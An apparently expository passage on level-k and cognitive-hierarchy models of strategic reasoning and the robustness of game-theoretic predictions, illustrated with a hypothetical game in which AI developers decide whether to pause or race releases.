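In a game with several stages, players can learn about one another's levels of reasoning. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) extends the cognitive hierarchy model to such games. Each player starts with beliefs about its rivals' levels and their private information, and updates these beliefs jointly after every move.

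Inferences about a rival's cost and its depth of reasoning depend on each other. Suppose a level 3 developer, with the cognitive-hierarchy beliefs above, learns that its rival raced in an earlier one-off round. Level 0 never races, so the rival must be at level 1 (probability 0.45) or level 2 (0.55). The rival's cost is below 0.05 with probability 0.8. If the developer then learns that the cost is between 0.05 and 0.08, the rival must be at level 2.

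A level 1 developer cannot make sense of the same event. It was sure that its rival would never race, so the rules of probability don't determine what it should believe next. Lin's level 0 avoids this problem by choosing at random at every turn, so a level 1 player never sees a move it had thought impossible. An analyst who wants a restrained level 0 in a game with several stages should at least let it race occasionally.

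### The anchor against the number of steps

All the pause-game results so far assume that a level-0 developer never races. The table shows the percentage of the time that a developer at each level races when that assumption changes.

| Level | Level-k, level 0 never races | Level-k, level 0 races half the time | Level-k, level 0 always races | Cognitive hierarchy, level 0 never races | Cognitive hierarchy, level 0 races half the time |
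|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 55 | 100 | 5 | 55 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 100 | 8 | 58 |
| 3 | 15 | 65 | 100 | 9.6 | 59.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 10.6 | 60.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10.6 | 60.6 |

In the level-k columns, replacing a level 0 that never races with one that races half the time has the same effect as ten extra steps of reasoning. In the cognitive hierarchy, no number of extra steps has as large an effect. If level 0 always races, as a developer would assume if it believed its rival was committed to racing, everyone from level 1 upwards races, regardless of depth. It is therefore more important to measure what AI executives assume about level 0 than how many steps of reasoning they take.

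This holds for the pause game and games like it, where each extra percentage point of expected racing produces another point of actual racing, so the anchor's influence passes undiminished from level to level. In the two-team example of Armstrong and colleagues' safety race, however, each step cuts the anchor's influence to a third when nobody knows any capabilities, so by level 3 even the most reckless anchor leads to almost full safety. In a stag hunt, the anchor determines the action at every level, because level 1 chooses whichever action does better against the anchor and every higher level copies it. Before arguing about anchors, it is therefore worth checking how strongly a player's best response depends on what the player expects others to do.

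### Where an anchor can come from

Level 0 is the behavior a shallow reasoner assumes of its rival, so evidence for an anchor should show what developers assume their rivals will do rather than what those rivals actually do.

One candidate for the anchor is the rival's public pledge, taken at face value. Crawford and colleagues describe a model of messages between enemies in which level 0 senders tell the truth and level 0 receivers believe them. A level 1 sender therefore lies, and a level 2 receiver assumes the opposite of what it hears. In the pause game, every developer gains if its rival pauses, whatever the developer itself plans to do, so every developer has a reason to promise restraint. A careful reader would learn nothing from the promise, but people often read less carefully. In one experiment that Crawford and colleagues discuss, most receivers trusted messages more than they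 should have, even though most senders exaggerated. An anchor that assumes the rival will show restraint is reasonable for a developer whose planning documents begin with its rival's announcements.

A rival's past conduct is another possible anchor for level 0. If a rival released eight of its last ten models without delay, a developer might start from a racing probability of 0.8. Level 1 then races 85% of the time, and level 4 always does. *A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast* (Evans, Gibbs and McGough, 2024) uses a similar anchor in a model of markets, where level 0 forecasts adapt over time. But a rival's past releases may have been strategic choices, made when less was at stake.

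Most researchers assume that a level 0 player chooses at random, with equal probability for each action. Camerer and colleagues adopt this assumption as a placeholder that later work could relax. It suits a developer that knows nothing about its rival, but it makes the probability of racing depend on how the analyst lists the actions. If the analyst starts with two actions and splits "race" into "race openly" and "race in secret", a level 0 developer races two-thirds of the time instead of half.

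Simple rules of thumb don't settle where to put the anchor either, because two rules that require no beliefs about the rival's reasoning put it near opposite ends of the scale. A developer that compares only the worst outcome of each action will always race, because −c is better than −1.05. One that compares only the best outcomes will pause unless its cost is below 0.05.

### Can the model fit anything?

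Critics object that an analyst can choose among the many available anchors after the fact to match whatever happened. The objection is right for the pause game. If developers race 55% of the time, they could be level 1 players with a random anchor or level 11 players with an anchor of complete restraint. Only a racing rate below 5% would contradict every combination of anchor and level. Being free to choose the levels creates a similar problem. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, give a game with two actions in which level 1 players take one and level 2 players take the other, so some mixture of the two levels fits any data.

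*How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) tested whether one assumption about level-0 behavior could explain play in several games. Subjects saw rows of boxes in which one label was the odd one out. Some pairs tried to choose the same box, some tried to choose different boxes, and others played hide and seek. If level 0 responds only to the labels, it should behave the same way in every role. Level-k then implies, after an allowance for errors, that subjects who were hiding, seeking or trying to differ would pick the odd box at least 31% of the time on average with four boxes, and 28% with eight. The actual rates were 22% and 16%. The paper also examined an earlier level-k account of hide-and-seek data and found that plausible versions of it could have matched seven of the 18 possible patterns.

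Defenders reply that the freedom is smaller than it looks. Crawford and colleagues point out that the hide-and-seek account added only one either-or choice, about which labels stand out, and that the mix of levels it estimated also explained early play in a card game. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues answer that the card game needed a new anchor. Crawford (2018) returned to the dispute in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, but the experimental result remains a problem for anyone who hopes to use the same anchor in different games.

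A more promising reply is to fix the anchor, level 0, by a general rule before looking at the case. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, found such a rule, which weighs four features that can be computed for any game in which players choose once and simultaneously. It greatly improved predictions of human play. An earlier model, GameNet, uses a neural network to learn level 0 entirely from data, and *ElementaryNet* (2025) questions whether a rule that complex still counts as non-strategic. If it doesn't, the anchor already contains some of the reasoning, and the steps above it are miscounted. Goeree and García-Pola show that assuming the levels follow a Poisson distribution is enough to make their example testable, because the share of players taking the first action must then lie between 1/2 and 5/8.

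The objection has less force against a robustness test, because the analyst doesn't need to pick a single anchor. They can ask which anchors would preserve the prediction and then judge whether a real developer might hold one of them. In the pause game, level 3 players in the level-k model are certain to race only if their anchor is a racing probability of at least 0.85. An anchor of 0.8, based on a record of eight hasty releases in ten, would fall just short.

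## Calculating how wrong a belief must be to change the result

In a game with two actions, a player that misjudges its rival's depth still chooses correctly as long as its expectation of the rival's behaviour stays on the right side of its threshold belief. Calculating how much error that allows takes four steps:

1. Find the threshold belief of each type that the prediction covers.
2. Vary two things separately: the level at which the rival really plays, and the level at which the player thinks it plays.
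3. For each pair of levels, record the player's action, the joint outcome and the player's regret.
4. Choose a set of plausible distributions of levels, and search it for the distribution that does the most damage to the prediction.

The analyst first fixes an anchor, then repeats the steps for any other anchor a real player might hold. Below, a level-0 developer in the pause game never races unless stated otherwise.

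### The threshold belief

A developer's threshold belief in the pause game is its cost minus 0.05, so with a cost of 0.5 it races once P, the probability that its rival races, reaches 0.45. To express this in terms of depth, suppose the developer thinks its rival is either a level-2 player, which races 10% of the time, or a full equilibrium reasoner, which always races. If it gives weight w to the second possibility, then

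P = 0.1(1 − w) + w,

which reaches 0.45 when w is about 0.39. The equilibrium prediction for this developer therefore holds even if it thinks a shallow rival is more likely than a deep one. The weight needed is only 6% at a cost of 0.2, but 83% at a cost of 0.9.

*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced a general measure of this kind. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player assigns a probability of at least p to the others playing their equilibrium actions. An equilibrium with a lower p can withstand more doubt about what the others will do. If both developers were known to have a cost of 0.5, racing by both would be 0.45-dominant and pausing by both would be 0.55-dominant.

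With three or more actions, the analyst has to map the whole region of beliefs for which each action is the best response. Goeree and García-Pola compared two games with three players and three actions, and level-k predicts the same play in both. Their subjects' average beliefs did not differ significantly between the games, but their choices did. One action was the best response to a much larger region of beliefs in one game than in the other. An analyst who reported only the predicted action at each level would have missed this difference.

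### Varying the real and the believed level

The table applies the second and third steps to developers A and B. Each cell gives A's regret, averaged over all of A's possible costs, followed by the chance that neither developer races. Level 20 stands for any rival that always races, including a full equilibrium reasoner.

| Level A expects of B | A's action at cost 0.5 | B really at level 2 | B really at level 5 | B really at level 10 | B really at level 20 |
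|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pause | 0; 77% | 0.011; 64% | 0.080; 43% | 0.404; 0% |
| 5 | Pause | 0.011; 63% | 0; 53% | 0.031; 35% | 0.280; 0% |
| 10 | Race | 0.080; 41% | 0.031; 34% | 0; 23% | 0.124; 0% |
| 20 | Race | 0.361; 0% | 0.245; 0% | 0.101; 0% | 0; 0% |

The two largest regrets come from confusing a level-2 player with an equilibrium reasoner. If A expects an equilibrium reasoner and meets a level-2 player, it races whatever the cost c, when it should have raced only at costs below 0.15. At higher costs it loses c − 0.15, which averages about 0.36 over all costs. If A makes the opposite mistake, it races only at costs below 0.15 when it should always have raced. At higher costs it loses 1.05 − c, which averages about 0.40 over all costs.

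Small misjudgements reduce A's payoff very little. As long as neither level reaches 20, A's average regret is half the square of its error about P, so being wrong by three levels produces an average regret of only 0.011. Only types with costs between the cut-off A uses and the correct one choose wrongly, and these types are close to indifferent.

Regret counts only A's losses, so it ranks the two large mistakes in a misleading order. Suppose A has a cost of 0.5. If A races because it overestimates a level-2 rival, A loses 0.35 and B loses 0.95 on average, since B has usually paused. If A pauses because it underestimates an equilibrium reasoner, A loses 0.55 but B gains 0.05. A policymaker who cares about both developers should worry more about the first mistake, although the second is worse for A.

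The prediction that at least one developer releases early is certain throughout the last row and the last column. It requires only that B races or that A expects B to race. The prediction that both developers race is certain only in the bottom right-hand cell.

An experiment with AI agents shows why the full grid is needed. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied how many steps each of two language-model agents reasoned about the other. The agents coordinated best when their reasoning was aligned, but giving them the same depth was not always enough. Two agents that each reasoned one step ahead could fail to coordinate because each assumed that the other would change its choice after a failed round.

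### Searching for the worst distribution

A developer rarely knows its rival's level, so it needs a belief about the distribution of levels. Its P is the average of the racing rates at each level, weighted by how likely it thinks each level is. The analyst therefore only needs to check the distributions that put as much weight as allowed on the levels with the highest or lowest racing rates, because these give the most extreme values of P.

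The analyst must first decide which distributions are plausible. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of two research traditions, concludes that real depth of reasoning rarely exceeds two levels. Suppose we use this as a guide and require at least 70% of the weight to be on levels 0 to 2, with no restriction on the rest. P is then highest, at 0.37, when 70% of the weight is on level 2 and 30% is on equilibrium reasoners. A developer with a cost of 0.5 pauses whichever of these distributions it believes. If we require only 60%, P can reach 0.46 and the developer might race. The developer is certain to pause only if the requirement is at least 61%, which is 100% minus the 39% already calculated.

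If the developer itself cannot settle on one distribution, it could choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. According to *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008), this rule gives an ordinary best response when the set of beliefs is small enough and leads to traditional worst-case reasoning when the set is large. In the pause game, a developer with a cost of 0.5 and the 60% set has a largest possible regret of 0.01 from pausing and 0.45 from racing, so it pauses. If it considers every P from 0 to 1 possible, its largest possible regret from pausing rises to 0.55 while that from racing stays at 0.45, so it races. A developer that uses this rule and widens its set out of caution may therefore end up racing.

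### Smooth games and the slope rule

Some decisions, such as how much effort to put into safety, are a matter of degree, and a small change in belief produces a small change in action. Suppose a firm's best level of effort is b + as, where s is the effort it expects from its rival. The slope a is the extra effort it makes for each extra unit it expects. Level-k play then follows

sₖ = b + asₖ₋₁.

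The equilibrium s\* satisfies s\* = b + as\*. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that each step of reasoning multiplies the distance from equilibrium by a, so

sₖ = s\* + aᵏ(s₀ − s\*).

*Dampening General Equilibrium* (Angeletos and Lian, 2022) derives an equivalent formula for an economy where each person's spending depends on what they expect others to spend. In the invented examples below, every game has an equilibrium of 50 and an anchor of 100.

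| Best response | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.8s | 90 | 82 | 75.6 |
| 35 + 0.3s | 65 | 54.5 | 51.4 |
| 90 − 0.8s | 10 | 82 | 24.4 |

Two steps of reasoning bring a firm within 5 units of equilibrium when the slope is 0.3, but it takes 11 steps when the slope is 0.8. The slope also limits how far a misjudgement can move a firm. A firm that expects a level-1 rival but meets an equilibrium reasoner is off by 4.5 units when the slope is 0.3 and by 32 when it is 0.8. If the firm's loss grows with the square of its error, its regret is about 50 times larger at the steeper slope.

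The slope is negative when a firm does less the more it expects its rival to do, which might happen if each could use the other's safety research. A level-1 firm that expects an effort of 100 does very little, so a level-2 firm that anticipates this does a lot. The errors alternate in sign because aᵏ is negative at odd levels and positive at even ones.

This has opposite effects on the group and on the individual firm. If half the firms are at level 1 and half at level 2, average effort is 46 when the slope is −0.8, compared with 86 when it is 0.8. But a firm that expects a level 1 rival and meets a level 2 rival is off by 57.6 units when the slope is −0.8, and by only 6.4 when it is 0.8.

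Angeletos and Lian consider this overshooting a flaw of the level-k model and point out that smoother models, such as the cognitive hierarchy, correct it. If the average is 1.5 steps, a cognitive-hierarchy player in the third game would choose 53.2 at level 2 and 51.4 at level 3. If a sweep produces alternating errors, it is worth rerunning it with the cognitive hierarchy before treating the errors as a forecast.

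An experiment by Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2019), in *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, supports the general point about sign. They had 1,432 students choose numbers from 0 to 100, with a prize for the number closest to a target. The target was 20 plus two-thirds of the others' average in one game and 100 minus two-thirds of it in the other, so both games had an equilibrium of 60. In groups of five, choices were on average 28.3 away from equilibrium in the first game, where the slope was positive, and 18.4 away in the second, where it was negative. Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, describe the general mechanism, in which players who reason deeply may either mimic or erase the effects of those who reason very little.

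There was no significant difference in groups of two, three or four, which is a problem for applying the result to a race between a few AI developers. With only two players, whoever is closer to 60 wins in both games, so the sign of the slope makes no difference. The sign could still matter for developers who earn their own payoffs instead of competing for a single prize. But Hanaki and colleagues had expected to see the effect in groups of three and four, and its absence there is harder to explain.

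The rule works well only if the slope is between −1 and 1. The racing probability in the pause game has a slope of 1, so the anchor's influence never fades. If the slope is above 1, each step of reasoning moves the prediction further from equilibrium. With a best response of −20 + 1.4s, the equilibrium is again 50, but an anchor of 60 leads to 64, 69.6 and 77.4, while an anchor of 40 leads to 36, 30.4 and 22.6. More reasoning therefore makes the prediction more sensitive to the anchor, and players who start on opposite sides of the equilibrium end up at opposite extremes.

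### Several rivals

Suppose a developer has five rivals and benefits from restraint only if all of them also show restraint. If it is 90% confident that each rival will, and treats their choices as independent, its confidence that all five will is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That is enough for it to hold back if it needs to be at least 55% sure of universal restraint, as a developer with a cost of 0.5 does in the pause game. If its confidence in each rival falls to 88%, its confidence in all five falls to 53%, and it races. With only one rival, it would hold back as long as it was at least 55% confident in that rival.

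The result depends heavily on whether rivals' choices are independent. If all five rivals are sure to make the same choice, perhaps because they rely on the same advisers, 90% confidence in one is 90% confidence in all. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) compared the assumptions of independent and perfectly correlated choices in a repeated game where cooperation succeeded only if everyone cooperated. Moving from two players to four leaves the threshold belief about each other player at 0.33 under perfect correlation but raises it to 0.69 under independence. First-round cooperation fell from 50.3% to 3.5%. When the experimenters also cut the cost of cooperating from $9 to $1, which brought the independent threshold back to 0.33, ongoing cooperation was not significantly different from the two-player game.

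The independent version predicted fairly well whether groups kept cooperating, but poorly how many people tried to cooperate in the first round. Earlier two-player experiments implied that first-round cooperation would fall by 26 percentage points, but it fell by 47. Deciding to join a pause is more like a first-round choice than a choice to keep cooperating. The calculation also assumes that players cannot talk. In one version where fewer than 1% of first choices were cooperative, letting players exchange messages beforehand raised the share to 95%.

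Extra rivals also reduce the depth of reasoning needed to produce a race. Suppose six developers play the pause game, and one that pauses loses 1.05 if at least one of the others races. Level 1 races 5% of the time, as before. A level-2 developer expects at least one of its five rivals to race with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, so it races 28% of the time. Level 3 races 85% of the time and level 4 always races, a point the two-player game took 20 levels to reach. The slope is close to 5 when racing is rare, so a small increase in racing at one level produces an increase nearly five times as large at the next. A prediction of a race that looks fragile for two developers may be much more robust for six, if each treats its rivals' choices as independent.

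### Errors in the analysis

Several mistakes by the analyst can make a prediction look more or less robust than it is:

- Varying only one player's depth. If the analyst raises A's ability to reason but not A's belief about B, the flat result can look like robustness. Raising the real and believed levels together gives zero regret everywhere, because A is never wrong.
- Stopping at low levels. In the two-player pause game, a developer with a cost of 0.5 pauses against every rival from level 0 to level 8. An analyst who tested only levels 0 to 3 would find no sign that this could change.
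- Testing a single type. The action of a developer with a cost of 0.5 switches abruptly between levels 8 and 9, while a developer with a cost of 0.03 never changes its action. The average over all types changes smoothly.
- Using one anchor. If level 0 races half the time, a developer with a cost of 0.5 races whatever level it expects, and its whole column of pauses disappears.
- Replacing a mixture of levels with its average. In the six-developer game, a population split evenly between levels 1 and 3 races 45% of the time, but level 2 races only 28% of the time.
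- Treating the payoffs as exact. An error of 0.05 in a developer's cost moves its threshold belief by as much as one level of reasoning does. If the result flips within the margin of error on the costs, a finer sweep of levels adds nothing.

Another mistake is to assume that every level best-responds perfectly. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) proposes a model in which players can make errors at each step, and make more of them at deeper steps. Even a constant error rate increases racing in the pause game. If every developer above level 0 takes the wrong action 5% of the time, and the others allow for this, level 2 races 18% of the time instead of 10%, and level 3 races 26% instead of 15%. The rival level at which a developer with a cost of 0.5 starts to race falls from 9 to 7. Most types at low levels want to pause, so most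 of their mistakes are early releases, and each higher level responds to the mistakes of the one below.

Analysts also tend to assume that all players know the anchor. Murayama (2015), in *Robust Predictions under Finite Depth of Reasoning*, examines a game in which two players each earn 1 if both attack, a lone attacker loses 2, and a player who stays out earns 0. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other player attacks with probability above 2/3. If the anchor is to attack and both players know it, players at every level of reasoning attack.

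Murayama then adds a tiny chance that one player's anchor is to stay out, and gives the players slightly different information about whether it is. A level-1 player that cannot rule out this anchor may think it slightly more likely than not, and so stays out. A level-2 player that cannot rule out facing such a level-1 player also stays out, and so on up the levels. In the level-k model, the doubt spreads unchecked because each player is certain that its rival is exactly one level below. In the cognitive hierarchy, high-level players still give weight to low-level rivals that follow the original anchor, so the prediction survives. An analyst who sees the two models diverge after adding a little doubt about the anchor should suspect this spread.

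## What the robustness theorems guarantee

Varying levels and anchors tests only the errors an analyst thinks to include. Game theorists have also proved theorems that cover every sufficiently small error at once, so an analyst who knows the players' beliefs only approximately can still apply them. But each theorem defines a small error differently, and some definitions exclude a player who stops reasoning early. The theorems grew out of two examples in which a slight doubt completely changes what players do.

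### The email game

Ariel Rubinstein published the email game in 1989. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, use the following version, with payoffs multiplied here by five. Two generals decide separately whether to attack. If the enemy is weak, each general gets 2 when both attack, and a general who attacks alone loses 3. If the enemy is strong, a general who attacks loses 2 if the other also attacks and 7 if not. A general who stays out gets 0. Against a weak enemy, attacking has a higher expected payoff than staying out only if the probability that the other general stays out is below 2/5.

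The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only general 1 learns which. If it is weak, general 1's computer emails general 2's computer, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost. Each general sees only the messages that his own computer has sent and received.

Elimination then runs as follows:

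1. If the enemy is strong, general 1 stays out, because attacking is dominated.
2. If general 2 has received nothing, either the enemy is strong (probability 1/2 at the outset) or the first message got lost (1/4). The enemy is therefore strong with probability 2/3, and general 2 stays out.
3. If general 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back, either that message got lost (1/4) or the reply did (1/8). General 2 has therefore received nothing, and will stay out, with probability 2/3. This exceeds 2/5, so general 1 stays out too.
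4. If general 2 has received one message but no confirmation of his reply, he gives probability 2/3 to the case in step 3, and stays out.

The argument repeats for any number of messages. After a long exchange, both generals know that the enemy is weak, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many steps, yet neither attacks. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, a joint attack would be an equilibrium. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real players would behave so differently in two situations that feel almost the same. He suspected that the prediction fails because people don't reason by mathematical induction.

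Weinstein and Yildiz also reverse the example by replacing the strong enemy with one so weak that attacking is dominant. General 2 now attacks if he has received nothing, general 1 attacks if he has heard nothing back, and by the same induction both attack however many messages they have received. A general who has received many messages has almost the same beliefs about the enemy in both versions, but whether he attacks depends on a possibility that both generals know to be false.

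### Slight noise about payoffs

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a similar effect in what economists now call a global game, where each player sees the payoffs with a little noise. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) describes a version in which two players decide whether to invest. Investing earns θ if the other player invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out earns 0. If both players know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, they are in a coordination game with two strict equilibria.

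Suppose instead that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 2, and that each player sees it with an independent error of at most ε. A player with a negative signal stays out. A player whose signal is just above 0 thinks the other's signal is lower with probability about 1/2, so it also stays out, because investing would lose nearly 1/2 on average. Repeating this reasoning rules out investing at higher and higher signals until the signal reaches 1/2, where the expected value of θ offsets the expected loss from investing alone. Similar reasoning starts from signals above 1, where investing is dominant, and rules out staying out at lower and lower signals. When ε is small, a player therefore invests if its signal is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below. This is the risk-dominant action, the one a player would choose if it thought the other equally likely to invest or stay out.

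This result requires players to reason through many rounds of elimination, and the number of rounds grows as the noise shrinks. Two signals can differ by at most 2ε, so each round moves the boundary by at most 2ε. With ε at 0.001, moving the boundary from 0 to 1/2 takes at least 250 rounds.

The selected equilibrium also depends on the kind of noise. Weinstein and Yildiz describe an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which the players also share a public signal. For any θ between 0 and 1, a low enough public signal makes everyone stay out and a high enough one makes everyone invest, even though the private signals are much more precise.

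### Every rationalizable action is the only one for some nearby type

Weinstein and Yildiz proved that such examples are the rule. Their theorem assumes a richness condition, that every action is strictly dominant for some possible payoffs. For any type in a model with finitely many types, and any action that is rationalizable for it, there are types with beliefs as close as we like to the original type's for which that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one under small enough further changes to these new types.

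"Close" means that the two types' beliefs nearly agree up to some high order, though they can differ completely beyond it. Weinstein and Yildiz imagine a researcher who can learn players' beliefs, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, but only up to a finite order and with some error.

An investment example from Heifetz and Kets, relabelled here as a decision about pausing, illustrates the theorem. Two developers are unsure whether extra safety testing is worthwhile.

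| Developer's action | Testing worthwhile, rival pauses | Testing worthwhile, rival races | Testing worthless, rival pauses | Testing worthless, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability a developer assigns to testing being worthwhile. Pausing earns 3p − 1 on average if the rival pauses and 3p − 2 if the rival races. A developer therefore pauses if p is above 2/3 and races if p is below 1/3, whatever it expects its rival to do. In between, it wants to match its rival.

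Suppose p is 1/2 for both developers and this is common belief, so both actions are rationalizable. Now suppose only A's beliefs at the thousandth order change, so that A believes that B believes, and so on for a thousand steps, that some developer is certain that testing is worthwhile. That imagined developer pauses. A developer sure of facing it earns 0.5 on average by pausing, so it pauses too, and repeating this reasoning shows that A must pause as well. If the imagined developer is instead certain that testing is worthless, A must race. Checking A's beliefs up to the 999th order would not distinguish these cases.

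Refinements are rules that game theorists use to choose among equilibria or rationalizable actions. For example, an analyst might predict that both developers will pause because that equilibrium is better for both. Weinstein and Yildiz show that a prediction from any equilibrium refinement is robust only if it is true of every rationalizable strategy, in which case the refinement wasn't needed to make it. This holds even if the analyst considers only finite models with a common prior. But when a type has just one rationalizable action, the prediction that it will take that action survives every sufficiently small change.

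The theorem matters most to an analyst who won't say which high-order beliefs are more likely than others. Weinstein and Yildiz consider a researcher who does, by giving some prior probability to plain common knowledge and some to each version of the email game. Very long exchanges of messages are rare under this prior, so if the researcher finds that beliefs agree up to a high order, they should become almost certain that the players have common knowledge, and can then use a refinement. Without a prior on the players' beliefs, an analyst can't use this argument.

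### Ruling out some payoffs

Richness is a demanding assumption, because an analyst often knows that some actions could never be dominant. Penta (2009), in *On the Structure of Rationalizability for Arbitrary Spaces of Uncertainty*, works without it. He starts with the set of actions that are dominant for some possible payoffs. He then adds any action that is the only best response to some belief about payoffs and about rivals who choose from that set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. Small changes in belief can make a rationalizable action the only rationalizable one if it belongs to the final set and the player can justify it by expecting rivals to choose from that set too. An *Erratum* to the published article, Penta (2013), tightened the last condition by requiring that the rivals' actions be justified in the same way.

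If no action could ever be dominant, the result guarantees nothing. But Penta also shows that Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem holds in full under quite weak conditions. If each player's actions run from low to high, and the lowest and highest could each be dominant, it is enough that, for some possible payoffs, players want to choose higher actions when their rivals do.

Games with several stages need separate treatment. A strategy can't be strictly better than another if the two differ only at a stage that play never reaches, so the original richness condition fails. Yi-Chun Chen and Penta each proved versions of the theorem for such games in 2012, using adapted richness conditions. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, drops richness and lets the analyst specify what players know about payoffs. He finds that the full theorem holds exactly when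 every rationalizable strategy of a type is the only rationalizable strategy of some type with the same information.

When that condition fails, a refinement can be robust. One that Wang studies requires a player to keep believing that its rivals are rational as long as their past moves allow it. This refinement is always robust, but under richness it rules nothing out, because any past move would be rational under some possible payoffs.

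Wang also considers two players who are unsure whether their actions are observable. A player's Stackelberg action is the one it would choose if it moved first and its rival could see the choice. Whatever the players' doubts about observability, predicting that each takes either its own Stackelberg action or the best response to its rival's is a robust refinement. This result assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge, so it doesn't cover mistakes about them.

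### Doubt about how far others reason

All the theorems so far assume that players reason without limit and that this is common belief. Heifetz and Kets relax this assumption. In their model, a type of depth k has beliefs only up to order k. A type of depth 1 has beliefs about payoffs and acts as if its rival might do anything. Depth here counts orders of belief rather than steps of best response, and Liu and Ziegler point out a similar ambiguity in the term "level-k". The two counts are closely linked, since Heifetz and Kets show that k rounds of elimination determine which actions are rationalizable for a type of depth k.

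Heifetz and Kets concentrate on types that depart very slightly from the standard assumption. These types reason without limit, believe that their rivals do, believe that their rivals believe it, and so on, but only up to some order m. Heifetz and Kets call this almost-common belief in an infinite depth. They prove that, however large m is, some such types have several rationalizable actions, all of which remain rationalizable for every nearby type. But in the standard model, a type never has more than one robustly rationalizable action if the payoffs are rich.

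The pausing example shows why. Suppose a developer of depth 1 has p = 1/2. It may pause or race, and the same is true at p = 0.49 or 0.51, so small errors in p don't change this. A developer of depth 2 with p = 1/2 that expects to face this rival may also do either, and the same argument works at any finite depth. A developer's beliefs end at its depth, so there is no thousandth order at which to introduce someone who is certain that testing is worthwhile.

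Next, suppose a developer reasons without limit, has p = 1/2, and believes that its rival is one of these types of finite depth. This developer may also do either. The same is true of a developer that believes it faces this one, and each repetition raises m by one. Beliefs at very high orders lose their influence because somebody in the chain has probably stopped reasoning before reaching them.

Heifetz and Kets apply the same argument to the global game. For any m, and for almost any signal between 0 and 1, both actions are rationalizable once the noise is small enough, so the risk-dominant action is no longer the only possibility. When the noise is tiny, ruling out the other action takes many rounds of reasoning, and here the reasoning stops before then.

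The result about equilibrium is more encouraging for analysts. For every m, there are models with mutual belief in unlimited depth up to order m in which every strict equilibrium is robust. This means that if the analyst has slightly misjudged what the players believe about payoffs or about each other's depth, the corrected model still has an equilibrium in which the corresponding types take the same actions. Types of finite depth make this possible because higher-order beliefs cannot change what they do.

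The theorem guarantees that such models exist, but an analyst would still have to argue that the players' beliefs resemble one of them. Robustness also doesn't help to choose between strict equilibria. In the global game, some of these models have one robust equilibrium in which everyone invests and another in which nobody does. The analyst still needs a refinement to choose between them, but can now use one without giving up robustness.

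A follow-up paper, *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* (2019), shows that several actions in the global game can be robustly rationalizable even if limited reasoning is only an "extremely remote rumor", meaning that someone suspects that someone suspects, and so on, that somebody's depth of reasoning might be finite. The chain of suspicions can be longer than any finite length.

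### When confidence fades

Strzalecki obtains a related result for the email game while keeping Weinstein and Yildiz's notion of closeness. He uses payoffs of 1 for a joint attack on a weak enemy and −2 for attacking alone, and assumes that level 0 always attacks. In the level-k model, general 1 at level k attacks after receiving more than k/2 messages, so no fixed number of messages is enough for every level. But Strzalecki shows that if players at high levels still put enough weight on levels well below their own, as they do in the cognitive hierarchy, there is a number of messages after which everyone attacks, however deeply they reason.

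The result still holds if some generals reason without limit, provided they make up less than a third of the population and know their share. However, the result depends heavily on the anchor, because if level 0 never attacks, nobody does.

Strzalecki suggests that limits on reasoning matter most in new games, drawing on Colin Camerer's experiment with a version of the email game. In the early rounds, no subjects stayed out after seeing six or more messages.

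*Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (Kneeland, 2016) compares how well limited-depth and equilibrium models predict behaviour in experiments on coordinated attacks. Limited-depth models predict the main findings, including that people tend to attack only when the signal passes a threshold and that they behave differently with public and private information. Equilibrium models get the roles of public and private information wrong. This is evidence for taking limited depth seriously in coordination problems, though the experiments don't show how deeply the leaders of an AI company reason.

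Players may instead reason to any depth but doubt each other's rationality. *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information* (Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) lets players' confidence in one another's rationality vary with the order of belief. Suppose each general is 90% sure that the other is rational, 90% sure that the other is 90% sure, and so on. In the third step of the email game, general 1 now thinks that general 2 will stay out with probability at least 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. This is still above 2/5, so the chain continues and nobody attacks. If confidence instead falls towards zero at higher orders, this minimum eventually drops below 2/5, and attacking becomes rationalizable again after enough messages.

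Germano and colleagues prove that this is true in general. Weinstein and Yildiz's result holds if confidence stays close enough to 1 at every order, but if confidence vanishes at high orders, the result fails and robust refinements become possible. For an analyst, whether developers fully trust each other's rationality therefore matters less than whether that trust fades at higher orders.

### What counts as a small change

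These theorems seem to contradict each other partly because they use different measures of closeness. The email game after many messages is a useful test, since it is close to common knowledge under some measures but not others.

| Two situations are close if | Is the email game after many messages close to common knowledge? |
|---|---|
| The players' beliefs nearly agree up to a high order (Weinstein and Yildiz, Strzalecki) | Yes |
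| The probabilities at the outset nearly agree (Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris) | No, because the enemy was strong with probability 1/2 |
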